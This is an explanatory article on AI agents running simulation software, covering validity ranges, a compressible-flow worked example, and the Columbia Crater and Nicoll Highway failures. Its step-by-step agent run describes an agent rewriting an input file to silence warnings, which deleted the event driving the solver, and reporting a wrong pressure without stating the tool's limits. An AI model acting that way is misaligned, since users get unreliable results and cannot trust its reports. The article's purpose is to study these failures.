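# AI agents that operate existing simulation software: reliability, validity ranges and misuse

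## What a simulation tool's validity range is, and how an agent uses such a tool

Simulation software uses equations that describe a physical system to compute how it will behave. Engineers and scientists use it to predict the flow of air around a wing, the stress in a bridge, the heat in a reactor core or the spread of injected carbon dioxide through rock, usually before building, loading or drilling the real thing. Users and developers have compared the established programs with measurements, some for decades, but always under particular conditions, and the programs will usually still run outside those conditions.

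AI agents now operate such programs. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results before it acts again. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent prepares the simulation, runs it, corrects what fails and returns an answer. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, list agents that already run packages for fluid flow, building structures and tunnels. They also asked seven language models to calibrate a simulation of dense sand against laboratory data, in three sessions each and with no human help. Twenty of the twenty-one sessions reached the targets. Agents can therefore operate the software, but a successful run does not establish that the program's results hold for the case the agent has given it.

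### What a solver does with its input file

A solver is a simulation program that computes physical behaviour from equations and an input file. A fluid solver uses equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and sometimes energy. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a shape as complicated as a car, so the program divides space into small cells (the mesh) and, where the flow changes with time, divides time into short steps. It replaces each equation with arithmetic that links neighbouring cells, then repeats the arithmetic until the results barely change. SimpleFoam, a solver in the open-source package OpenFOAM, solves for velocity, pressure and turbulence in turn, using each solution in the next equation, as OpenFOAMWiki describes.

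The input file is the text that gives the solver the geometry, materials, equations, boundary conditions and numerical settings. In OpenFOAM, this input is split into several plain text files in three directories, as described in CFD Direct's *What are the case configuration files in OpenFOAM?* One directory holds the mesh, the physical properties and the choice of physical models. Another holds the start and end times, the time step, the numerical schemes and the tolerances at which the program stops iterating. The third holds the initial values and boundary conditions, such as the speed of the air entering the region. Other solvers use a single file with a large vocabulary. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) counted roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes in the input format of GEOS, a simulator for underground flow and rock mechanics.

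The solver works only from this text. If the text describes a different wing or a different kind of air from what the user intended, the solver will simulate what the text describes, and its results may be very accurate for that case.

### Verification, validation and convergence

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking, against measurements, that the equations describe the real system well enough for a stated use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes the same distinction, in that verification compares a model with its own specifications and validation compares it with the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves equations that describe the wrong physics.

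Convergence is a weaker property than either. A solver has converged when its numerical answer stops changing with further iterations, a finer mesh or shorter time steps. In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) warns that a converged solution is "no guarantee that the model meets accuracy requirements", and adds that only comparison with measurements can show whether it does. The warning matters more for agents than it did for people, because a program can read convergence from a log, while the evidence for validation is usually in a laboratory report.

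Calibration can also be mistaken for validation. Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters until its output agrees with the data, as the agents did with the sand. The calibrated model will naturally agree with that data, so NASA advises developers to tune on one part of the measurements and test on the rest. NASA also observes that a single change can improve the match in one scenario and spoil it in another.

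### The validity range

The validity range of a tool is the set of conditions under which someone has shown its results to be accurate enough for a stated use. In symbols, let x stand for a full set of inputs, p(x) for the tool's prediction of some quantity q, m(x) for the measured value of q, and ε for the largest error that the decision can bear. The validity range for q and ε is then

V(q, ε) = all x for which |p(x) − m(x)| ≤ ε.

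Two things follow from writing it this way. A tool has no single validity range, since a new quantity or a stricter tolerance gives a new region. And nobody ever knows V completely, because measurements exist at a limited number of points and engineers must judge how far the agreement extends around them. (Measurements have errors of their own, so in practice engineers compare two bands of uncertainty and not two numbers.)

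Suppose a team has tested a solver against wind-tunnel data for a wing. The solver's validity range includes numerical bounds on inputs, such as air speeds from 30 to 100 metres a second and wing angles from 0 to 15 degrees. It also includes physical assumptions, such as that the air keeps a fixed density and that the wing carries no ice. Checking the speed and angle would not reveal ice. There are limits on the mesh and the time step too, because cells thicker than the layer of slow air next to the surface cannot represent that layer. The range also depends on the quantity predicted, since the team may have compared lift but not drag, which depends much more on friction in that thin layer. Finally, it depends on the accuracy that the decision needs. An error of 5% in lift might be fine for choosing between two early sketches but too large for certifying an aircraft.

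Bounds on single inputs are the easiest part of a validity range to write down and check, but they can mislead. Suppose the team tested steep angles, up to 15 degrees, only at speeds below 50 metres a second, and tested higher speeds only at angles below 4 degrees. A request for 95 metres a second at 14 degrees is within both bounds, but no test came close to it. NASA's standard defines the "domain of validation" as a region that encloses *sets* of inputs for which the model compares favourably with its reference data, so it takes combinations of inputs into account. Covering those combinations takes many tests. With ten inputs, just trying every combination of lowest and highest values takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests, and engineering models often have far more than ten inputs.

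An agent usually calls a solver through a wrapper, a software layer that can check the solver's inputs and outputs. A wrapper that compares each input only with its own minimum and maximum would accept a wing at high speed and a steep angle, even if the solver isn't valid for that combination. When a wrapper does detect an out-of-range value, it can block the run, attach a warning, or clamp the input, which means moving it to the nearest permitted value.

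Without such checks, the solver will generally still produce a number. NASA's standard uses the term "M&S limits" (for models and simulations) for the widest bounds within which a program produces results at all. According to the standard, users can extrapolate beyond the validated region while staying inside these limits. Silent errors, which are runs that finish and look plausible but are physically wrong, arise between the edge of the validated region and the M&S limits.

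A result outside the validity range may still be right, but nobody has shown that it is. NASA accepts in the handbook that exploration and research often push a model past its data, asks for more testing when that happens, and lets the validated region grow if later measurements agree. A simple model can also have a wide validity range. NASA's example is a tool that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when parts of the station shade them. The tool uses simplified geometry and neglects most reflected light, but NASA gives it the top grade for validation because engineers compared it with telemetry and video from orbit, across all the station's operating conditions and for every quantity the tool predicts.

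### A worked example: air of fixed density

Many fluid solvers treat the density of air as constant, which removes an unknown and makes the equations easier to solve. This assumption is very nearly true for flow with a low Mach number M, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound.

NASA's *Interactive Isentropic Flow* gives the formula needed to see where the assumption fails. For air that speeds up smoothly, with no friction or shock waves (isentropic flow), the density ρ compares with the density ρₜ of the same air at rest as

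ρ/ρₜ = (1 + (γ − 1)M²/2)^(−1/(γ − 1)),

where γ, the ratio of the two specific heats of the gas, is about 1.4 for air. At Mach 0.3 the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 1.018, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives 0.956, a density loss of 4.4%. At Mach 0.8 the bracket is 1.128, the ratio is 0.740 and the loss is 26.0%.

The error in a result can differ from the error in the density. For example, at the nose of a body, where the oncoming air comes to a stop, a fixed-density calculation gives a pressure rise of half the density times the speed squared, or γM²/2 times the surrounding pressure. The companion formula for isentropic flow gives the true rise.

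| | Mach 0.3 | Mach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at sea level | about 102 m/s | about 272 m/s |
| Density loss, compared with air at rest | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Pressure rise at the nose, isentropic (surrounding pressure = 1) | 0.0644 | 0.524 |
| Pressure rise at the nose, density fixed | 0.0630 | 0.448 |
| Error of the fixed-density result | 2.2% too low | 14.6% too low |

An error of 2.2% is acceptable for most design work, though it might be too large for calibrating an airspeed instrument. An error of nearly 15% in a pressure load is serious for almost any purpose. Errors in other quantities are worse. At Mach 0.8, the air that speeds up over a wing can exceed the speed of sound and form a shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure and density. A solver with fixed density cannot produce that jump, however fine the mesh.

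NASA's Glenn Research Center shows that the fractional change in air density is −M² times the fractional change in speed, where M is the Mach number, so density changes grow quickly as the Mach number rises. When air at Mach 0.3 speeds up by a tenth, its density falls by about 0.9%. At Mach 0.8, the same fractional increase in speed lowers the density by about 6.4%.

A solver of this kind can converge at both 102 and 272 metres a second. The speed of sound does not appear in its equations, so nothing in the run depends on the Mach number. In OpenFOAM's incompressible solvers, density does not appear separately either. The solvers work with pressure divided by density, and the user multiplies the result by a constant reference density afterwards, as OpenFOAM's *Kinematic pressure* explains.

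Engineers have long known this limit and documented it widely. Ansys' *When to Use the Compressible Flow Model* says that users of the company's commercial software can safely ignore density changes at Mach numbers much less than 1. NASA's *Role of the Mach Number* puts the boundary at about 250 miles an hour, which is Mach 0.33 at sea level. Both limits are given in documentation, and a simulation can finish without anyone having read it.

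OpenFOAM's simpleFoam solver is for incompressible flow, so a user simulating compressible flow needs a different solver. One option is rhoSimpleFoam, which calculates density from pressure using an equation of state (OpenFOAMWiki, *RhoSimpleFoam*). This solver covers a wider range of flows, but its range is still limited if the user pairs it with the equation for a perfect gas. NASA uses that equation as an example of an assumption with limited validity, because it is good for subsonic and mildly supersonic flight but doubtful for a capsule entering a planet's atmosphere, where the gas becomes hot enough to behave differently.

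### One agent run, step by step

The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard that lets an agent connect to a server, learn what tools the server offers and call them. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. Developers write a tool once, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) calls the protocol the standard method for connecting agents to external tools.

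Each tool comes with a declaration that contains its name, a description of what it does, and a list of its parameters with a description of each. A developer can include limits there but doesn't have to, and limits set separately for each parameter can still allow an invalid combination, such as the fast, steep wing. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a research assistant of this type as a policy that picks a sequence of actions given a goal and a set of tools. This description also includes a validity range only if someone has written it into the goal or the tools.

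For example, a user might ask such an agent for the pressure on the nose of an instrument pod carried by an aircraft flying at 272 metres per second near sea level.

1. *Request.* The user gives a speed, no Mach number, and no hint of what the answer is for. **Validity decision:** how large an error is acceptable. Unless the agent asks, a default settles it. Taverniers and colleagues built a system that records each default its fixed rules supply, but the record leaves out the values that the language model itself writes into the file.

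2. *Choice of tool.* The agent picks simpleFoam or rhoSimpleFoam. **Validity decision:** whether the density of the air may stay fixed. This is the most consequential choice of the run and it takes one word. It may not look like a choice at all. OpenFOAM ships with a popular tutorial on the flow round a motorcycle, and an agent that adapts it takes over an assumption that is perfectly sound for motorcycles.

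3. *Input file.* The agent writes the mesh, the boundary conditions, the turbulence model and the tolerances. **Validity decision:** whether these fit together and fit the pod. Parts that are acceptable one by one can still be wrong as a set. In one test Taverniers and colleagues gave the rock that seals an underground store the permeability of the storage rock beneath it. The number was admissible, the simulation finished, and the checks on its output found nothing amiss.

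4. *Execution.* The solver runs. Nobody makes a validity decision here, because the file already contains them all.

5. *Error messages.* The agent has misremembered the name of a setting, and the solver rejects it. The agent looks the name up. There is no validity decision in this step either, though there could have been an opportunity for one. Han and colleagues measured such a lookup in PFC, a commercial program for granular materials: to find out how to set the velocity of one particle, an agent read 3,381 of the 241,283 tokens (word fragments) in the command documentation, or 1.4%. That is efficient, and it is also a good way never to meet the page on when to use the compressible model.

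6. *Repair.* The agent edits the file and runs it again until the error goes away. **Validity decision:** whether the repaired file still describes the requested problem. A coarser mesh, a looser tolerance or a simpler physical model will often cure a crash. Taverniers and colleagues saw an extreme case during development, when their system rewrote a whole input file to get rid of some warnings about scheduled events. The rewrite also deleted the event that drove the solver, and the program exited without computing a single time step.

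7. *Report.* The agent answers that the pressure at the nose is about 45 kilopascals above the surroundings. The right figure is about 53. **Validity decision:** whether to state the limits along with the number. NASA requires users either to stay within the permitted limits or to mark the results with a "placard", a visible warning attached to the plot or table.

The solver's messages help the agent with steps 5 and 6 but hardly at all with step 2. An unknown keyword stops the run at once, and the agent fixes it within seconds, but the wrong treatment of density produces no message. An agent's success rate on a benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these steps the score covers.

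An agent also changes the user's role. Han and colleagues compare three ways of working: a person alone at the program, a person who carries text back and forth to a chatbot, and a person with an agent. In all three, the person sets the task and accepts the result, but with an agent the person may make none of the choices in between. An engineer who receives a pressure and a convergence plot from an agent has much less occasion to question the choice of solver than one who typed "simpleFoam" themselves.

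Developers can build some protection into the solver or its wrapper. NASA's handbook recommends checking inputs against bounds, checking whether a lookup has gone past the table's range, and reporting when a solver reaches its maximum number of iterations before it converges. It also lets developers leave such checks out of the compiled program when speed matters. The pod would need only one extra line of code, which would divide the speed by the speed of sound and stop if the result is above 0.3. Somebody who knows the physics has to write that line, and most solvers would need many such lines.

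### Solver, surrogate or the agent's own model

An agent can call a surrogate instead of the solver. A surrogate is a fast approximate model fitted to the outputs of a slower solver. The agent can also answer directly, from what it learned in training or from a small model that it writes on the spot.

The reason to call the solver is that other people have verified it, compared it with measurements and published where it fails. This gives the agent a validity range, which helps only if the agent consults it. The drawback is that the solver can be slow. The granular simulations that Han and colleagues work with can last hours or days, which rules out trying thousands of designs.

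The only reason to use a surrogate is speed. Once fitted, it returns in moments what the solver would take hours to compute. But NASA points out that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the solver behind it, plus some of its own. One fitted to simpleFoam runs at Mach 0.8 would reproduce the 15% error. A surrogate based on machine learning can also fit its test data too closely and do badly on other inputs. Fitting a surrogate takes many solver runs, and Han and colleagues note that engineers who use one to calibrate a simulation must still check the parameters it returns in further runs of the real solver.

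The agent's own answer needs no licence or cluster, and is sometimes the best of the three. For the pressure on the nose of the pod, the one-line isentropic formula is much more accurate than the fixed-density solver, and a capable model can supply it. The objection is that an answer from memory, or from a program written a minute ago, has no record of tests, even when the agent gets the physics right. Its validity range is therefore unknown, and the user cannot tell a sound result from a lucky one. Memory is also unreliable for operating the software. Han and colleagues warn that a command written from training data may not exist in the program, or may mean something else there.

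GeoMCP, a server described by Han and colleagues, offers some middle ground. It gives agents textbook methods of soil engineering, each stored on a card with its equations, units and limits of applicability. A separate program evaluates the card, so the agent gets a result as fast as a formula allows and still has the method's limits on hand.

NASA's handbook, approved in February 2026, covers these options unevenly. A machine-learning surrogate is subject to the same assessment as any other model when a critical decision depends on it. The handbook also covers the use of AI to produce a simulation's inputs or automate part of the work, and calls for an assessment of how this affects the credibility of the results. But it excludes generative AI tools, so it has no specific procedure for an agent that reads a request, picks the solver and writes the file.

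### Misapplication and deliberate misuse

NASA's standard distinguishes four uses of a model: the intended use, for which its developers built it; the permissible use, which the organisation has formally allowed; the proposed use, which somebody now wants; and the actual use. Before a run, the user is supposed to compare the proposed use with the permissible one. Misapplication, the unintended use of a tool outside its validity range, happens when that comparison fails or is never made. The agent that uses simpleFoam to simulate a pod at Mach 0.8 misapplies it. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, engineers misapplied Crater, a damage model, by running it far beyond its test data.

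Deliberate misuse is use of a tool by someone who intends harm. It can take place entirely within the validity range, because a person who designs a weapon with a solver wants accurate results as much as any engineer does. Misuse and misapplication therefore need different safeguards. A wrapper that rejects inputs outside the tested region prevents misapplication, but it does not stop a competent attacker, and it may help a less competent one by steering them back to conditions in which the solver is reliable. Controls on who may use a tool and for what purpose may stop an attacker, but they would not prevent a misapplication like that of the instrument pod.

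## The Columbia accident: a damage model used far beyond its test data

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven people on board died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a block of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January. It struck the left wing at roughly 775 feet per second (about 530 miles an hour) and broke the heat shield on the wing's leading edge. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside.

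Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact. They could not see whether the wing had a hole, so they had to estimate the damage by calculation. Engineers from Boeing, a NASA contractor, did this over the weekend of 18 and 19 January with a program called Crater. Nobody had previously used Crater to assess damage to a shuttle in orbit.

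### What Crater computed

Crater is much simpler than a solver. It is a single formula for the depth p of the hole that a piece of debris makes in one of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρₚ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

L, d and ρₚ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the tile, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's hard coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The factor 0.0195 comes from experiments.

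Apollo engineers devised the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids, and later engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to judge whether ice falling off the tank could damage the shuttle. The experiments behind it used pieces of ice and foam no larger than 3 cubic inches, slightly more than the volume of a golf ball, each aimed at a single tile. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

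The foam that hit Columbia was far larger than any test piece. Boeing's analysts made two estimates of its size from the film, 20 by 20 by 2 inches (800 cubic inches) and 20 by 16 by 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches), according to the board's account, reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*. The larger estimate is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The board's own best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of that piece.

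| Input | Range covered by tests or limits | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches (board), 1,920 (Boeing's larger estimate) |
| Diameter, d | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |

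A wrapper that checked the foam's properties against the formula's limits would have accepted its density, speed and proportions and flagged only its diameter. The engineers already knew about the size mismatch and had put it on a slide. Their mistake was in how they interpreted a result they knew was outside the range.

The analysts used Crater anyway because it gave an answer quickly. More general structural codes could handle a wider range of debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because comparing them with test data would have taken too long. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work to Houston from Huntington Beach, California, where a more experienced team had done or overseen every previous Crater analysis. Nobody in Houston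 asked that team for help.

### Why the engineers discounted the tile result

That February, the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* reported that, in Boeing's Crater analysis, the foam might have penetrated more than three inches in places where the tile was less than two inches thick. Taken literally, this meant the aluminium under the tile would be exposed during re-entry.

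The engineers had two reasons for not taking Crater's prediction literally. First, the formula leaves out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. This is a sensible physical argument, although nobody had tested or calculated whether that layer would stop a block of this size. Second, they considered Crater "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than engineers found in the calibration tests. They therefore assumed that the real hole would be shallower than predicted.

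That inference fails outside the tested range. The tests showed that the predicted depth was greater than the measured depth for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. Nobody had measured the depth for debris of 1,920 cubic inches, so the engineers did not know whether the model's prediction was too high or too low, or by how much.

A formula that overestimates damage from small pieces can underestimate it for large ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Crater predicts twice the real depth for a 3-cubic-inch piece. A block of the same shape with 640 times the volume is 8.6 times larger in each dimension, and if speeds and materials stay the same, the formula predicts a hole 8.6 times deeper. If the real depth grew with the 1.5th power of linear size, it would be 25 times greater. Crater would then predict only about two-thirds of the real depth, a dangerous underestimate.

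There was also a specific reason to doubt that Crater would remain conservative for a much larger piece of foam. Boeing's slide, *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, states that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile's *coating*. Soft foam needs a lot of energy to break that coating, so a small piece may do no damage where the formula predicts some. The slide adds that foam can do significant damage once it is through the coating. At equal speed and density, a block with 640 times the volume has 640 times the energy, so the frequent failure of small pieces to break the coating is very weak evidence of how deep a large one would go.

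Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who had led a 1990 study of tile risks, thought the claim that Crater was conservative was weak even inside the tested range. She told the Los Angeles Times that Boeing had inferred it from "a very small number of samples".

Engineers routinely correct a tool for a known bias, and doing so would have been right for a piece of ice the size of a golf ball. But here the tool was so far outside its range that its alarming result was poor evidence either way about whether the tile had a hole in it. The engineers needed other evidence, such as a photograph of the wing.

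### From ice to foam on the leading edge

Crater does not apply to the leading edge, which has panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead of tiles. This material is a brittle composite that withstands higher temperatures. For the panels, the engineers used a similar algorithm that others had calibrated in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at reinforced carbon-carbon. The algorithm was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be.

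For the Columbia strike, the algorithm predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths included one in which it hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, so the two results together implied a hole. But foam is less dense than ice, and the engineers judged, without doing a calculation, that foam would not penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

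The two cases differed in mass and impact angle as well as density. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but each test cylinder had a volume of only 2.3 cubic inches and weighed about 0.075 pounds. A foam block of 1,920 cubic inches weighs about 2.7 pounds, or 36 times as much. The angle also made the impact worse, since at equal speed an object striking at 21 degrees has 38% more velocity into the surface than one striking at 15 degrees.

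Modelling by the Southwest Research Institute, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), treats the load on a panel as the pressure of the impact combined with the area it covers, so mass alone does not determine whether a panel breaks. Low density reduces the pressure, but a large block spreads it over a much larger area. The engineers allowed for the lower pressure but had no data on the effect of the larger area.

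### What the impact tests found

After the accident, investigators used a gas gun to fire foam at parts of a shuttle wing. They first fired five shots at tiles on a landing-gear door, at angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two did no damage, and the other three left only small gouges that started at the edges of tiles.

Southwest's model explains why. Foam starts to crush a tile when its velocity perpendicular to the surface exceeds about 224 feet per second. That velocity is the foam's full speed times the sine of the impact angle, so foam moving at 775 feet per second must hit at about 17 degrees or more. The foam would have hit the tiled underside at about 5 degrees, with only 68 feet per second into the surface. At the first estimate of 30 turns a second, spin could have added another 150 feet per second at the end of the block, enough to damage tile in a strike at 8 degrees. At the later estimate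 of 18 turns a second, it would have added about 90, which is not enough at that angle.

So the engineers were probably right about the tiles, but they had not shown it by arguing that their model was conservative. Southwest also extrapolated from small pieces, since it developed its model with one-inch cubes of foam. But in its theory, the point at which damage begins depends on the strength and density of the materials, not on the size of the block. That gave a physical reason to expect the result to hold at larger sizes, and the door tests then checked it.

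In the leading-edge tests, a 1.67-pound foam block cracked a panel taken from the shuttle Discovery. A second block, fired at 777 feet per second at a panel from Atlantis, made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. The angle in that test was 25.1 degrees, which included an allowance for spin, so it did not exactly reproduce the 21-degree case. Still, the 1984 algorithm's prediction of penetration turned out to be right, and the engineers' correction had removed that warning.

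The board concluded that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for assessing debris damage to the heat shield. It recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based models, with damage thresholds that would trigger an inspection or repair. Such models also have limits. Southwest had no way to calculate when a panel would fail, so it computed the stresses and estimated the breaking point from the two panel tests. Physics-based models can also be fast. Tech Briefs describes a tile-damage model, built from engineering principles and impact data, that covers three specific types of foam and produces a result in less than a second.

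### How the uncertainty was lost before it reached managers

The engineers presented their work at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. In the 40-minute briefing, they stressed how uncertain the results were. But their slide on Crater had "conservatism" in its title, and the note that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" came only at the bottom, with the foam volumes, which were 1,920 cubic inches in flight and 3 in the tests. The note was in effect the placard that NASA's later modelling standard calls for, but a busy reader could miss it there. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, suggested putting "irrelevance of two models" in the title instead.

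An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing for the mission's managers in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, but none about Crater, which he called the "official evaluation tool". The leading edge was mentioned briefly, as not an issue if the foam had hit it. The managers asked no technical questions, and the minutes of the meeting left out the foam strike.

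The engineers had also tried to get military images of the wing as better evidence. Managers asked whether the need was "mandatory", but without the images the engineers could not show that it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this reversed the burden of proof, since engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. According to the findings in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, the conclusions about the leading edge rested mainly on judgment and experience rather than analysis.

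The board gave NASA's organisation and history as much weight as the foam, and did not blame only Crater or the people who ran it. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They were under pressure to keep to the launch schedule for the International Space Station, and safety staff at the meetings raised no challenge. Some managers had decided by the afternoon of 17 January, before anyone had run Crater, that the strike was not a safety issue, so a better damage model might not have changed their minds.

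The engineers' verdict still affected later decisions. On 29 January a NASA official accepted an offer of military images, but only on a low-priority basis, because the mission's managers had already concluded that the shuttle was safe. Nobody took any pictures. By then it was probably too late for a rescue. The board found that NASA might have been able to send Atlantis to the crew if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, that the damage could be catastrophic. The engineers had run Crater on the third and fourth days, before that deadline.

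## The Nicoll Highway collapse: the wrong soil model in sound software

At about 3.30 p.m. on 20 April 2004, the walls of a deep excavation in Singapore caved in along about 110 metres, killing four workers. A stretch of the Nicoll Highway, a six-lane road, sank into the hole, but no motorists were on it at the time. The excavation was for an underground railway tunnel and had reached about 30 metres of its planned 33-metre depth, according to *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*, the interim report of the official Committee of Inquiry.

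The designers had analysed the walls with PLAXIS, a finite-element program. It divides the ground and the structure into small elements and computes how they deform and what forces they carry as workers dig out the soil in stages. The users' error was in the choice of a setting, which made soft clay stronger in the calculation than it was in the ground. They therefore had no out-of-range number to notice, unlike the engineers who ran Crater for Columbia, who knew that their piece of foam was far too big for the model.

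### The excavation

The contractor, the Nishimatsu-Lum Chang joint venture, cast two concrete walls in the ground about 20 metres apart and dug out the soil between them. Steel struts across the gap held the walls apart, with a new level every 3 to 3.5 metres of depth. At most struts, a horizontal steel beam called a waler spread the strut's push along the wall. On the day of the collapse, nine levels were in place and the tenth was about to go in.

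The ground was sand fill on top of about 30 metres of soft marine clay. Endicott (2013) points out in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* that builders in Singapore had dug railway stations in similar ground since the early 1980s, but only to 18 or 20 metres. PLAXIS was also new to Land Transport Authority projects; the Authority owned the railway. The designers first used PLAXIS to check an older program, then dropped the older one. The committee later asked for stricter review whenever "a known technology is extended beyond the normal range of application".

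### Drained and undrained soil

Soil consists of grains with water in the pores between them, and the grains and water share any load. The grains carry the effective stress, σ′ = σ − u, where σ is the total stress and u is the pore pressure, the pressure of the water. Friction between grains depends on the effective stress, so a rise in pore pressure weakens soil even if the load stays the same.

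Soil behaves as drained when water has time to flow out under load and the extra pore pressure disappears, as usually happens in sand. Clay behaves as undrained during an excavation because it lets water through so slowly that almost none escapes. Since water barely compresses, the volume of the clay stays constant. The designers correctly treated the marine clay as undrained.

The Mohr-Coulomb model is the simplest common description of soil strength. It gives the shear stress τ at which soil fails as

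τ = c′ + σ′ tan φ′,

where c′ is the cohesion (strength that remains at zero effective stress) and φ′ is the friction angle. The same rule gives the largest shear stress that the soil can carry, its undrained shear strength cᵤ, as

cᵤ = c′ cos φ′ + s′ sin φ′,

where s′ is the mean effective stress, here the average of the largest and smallest effective stresses in the cross-section, at the moment of failure.

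PLAXIS offered two ways to enter the strength of undrained clay. In Method B, the user enters the strength, cᵤ, directly, usually from field tests. In Method A, the user enters c′ and φ′ and switches on the undrained setting, and the program calculates the strength from the stresses. Ng (2021) explains in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* that Method A is commercially attractive because clay grows stronger as a load slowly squeezes water out of it, and a designer who uses Method A can count that gain and build more cheaply.

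### How Method A overstated the strength

The problem with Method A is the value of s′ it produces at failure. Soil in the basic Mohr-Coulomb model is elastic until it fails, so shearing changes its shape without a tendency to change its volume. Because the undrained setting also fixes the volume, s′ stays constant during loading. The shear stress rises until it reaches the friction limit for the original s′.

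Real soft clay has loosely packed grains, which tend to move closer together when the clay is sheared. Trapped water prevents this and takes over part of the load the grains were carrying. Pore pressure rises, s′ falls, and the clay reaches its friction limit at a lower shear stress.

An example with round numbers, which do not come from the inquiry, shows the size of the effect. A soft clay has a friction angle of 24 degrees and zero cohesion. At the depth considered, the vertical effective stress is 100 kPa and the horizontal effective stress is 0.59 times that, or 59 kPa. The initial mean effective stress is therefore (100 + 59)/2 = 79.5 kPa. Method A keeps that value constant, so the strength is 79.5 × sin 24° = 79.5 × 0.407, or about 32 kPa. In the field, the undrained strength of soft clay is typically about 0.22 times the vertical effective stress, which gives 22 kPa.

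| | Method A | Typical soft clay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effective stress before loading | 79.5 kPa | 79.5 kPa |
| Mean effective stress at failure | 79.5 kPa | 54 kPa |
| Undrained shear strength | 32 kPa | 22 kPa |

Method A overestimates the strength by 47% here, although the friction angle is the same in both columns. Even a perfect laboratory measurement of φ′ would not correct this error, because the model leaves out the 25 kPa drop in effective stress that occurs when load shifts from the soil grains to the pore water.

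Estimates of the error at the actual site vary. Richard Davies, a consultant who investigated the collapse for the Land Transport Authority, put the overestimate at about 50%, according to a report in the trade magazine Tunnels & Tunnelling on a meeting of British engineers. Endicott puts it at about 18%. In the illustrative case, an 18% error would mean a real strength of 27 kPa instead of 22, so much of the disagreement may be about how strong the clay actually was.

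The site's history made Method A riskier still. The clay was still settling under fill placed about 30 years earlier, and engineers had measured leftover water pressures of up to 3 metres of water, about 30 kPa. Method A derives strength from effective stress, so an analysis that treats such clay as fully settled will overstate its strength even more. Davies saw signs that the clay was still settling in cone tests, in which engineers push an instrumented probe into the ground. The clay's strength hardly increased with depth below a stiffer layer that divides it.

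### What the error did to the wall

According to Endicott, Method A made the force on the wall only about 4% too low for any one stage of digging. But the errors accumulated over the many stages, and the final computed deflection was about half of what Method B gives. The bending moment, which determines how thick and heavily reinforced a wall must be, was too low by a similar amount. Davies also found that Method A had underestimated bending moments by a factor of two, and Ng reports the same 50% shortfall for both deflection and bending moment from later analysis.

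The walls were 0.8 metres thick. Ng says walls for an excavation this deep in such poor ground are usually about 1.5 metres thick, which engineers also chose when they rebuilt the station nearby.

Ng recommends checking computer output by hand, but some hand checks would have missed this error. One rule of thumb for strut loads estimates the pressure on the wall as γH − 4mcᵤ, where γ is the unit weight of the soil, H is the depth, m is an empirical factor and cᵤ is the strength of the clay. With Ng's values (γ = 18 kN/m³, H = 33 m, m = 0.4 and cᵤ = 30 kPa), the pressure is 546 kPa. Raising the strength by half, to 45 kPa, lowers the pressure to 522 kPa, a change of 4%, which is too small to raise suspicion. Ng's check on the bending moment would have been more useful because it doesn't use the clay's strength, so it doesn't depend on the choice between Methods A and B. But it gives only an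 order of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two might still have passed.

### The connection that failed first

The Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) names two critical design errors, one in the soil model and the other in the connections between the struts and the walers. The connection error was in the steel design, so a better soil model would not have corrected it.

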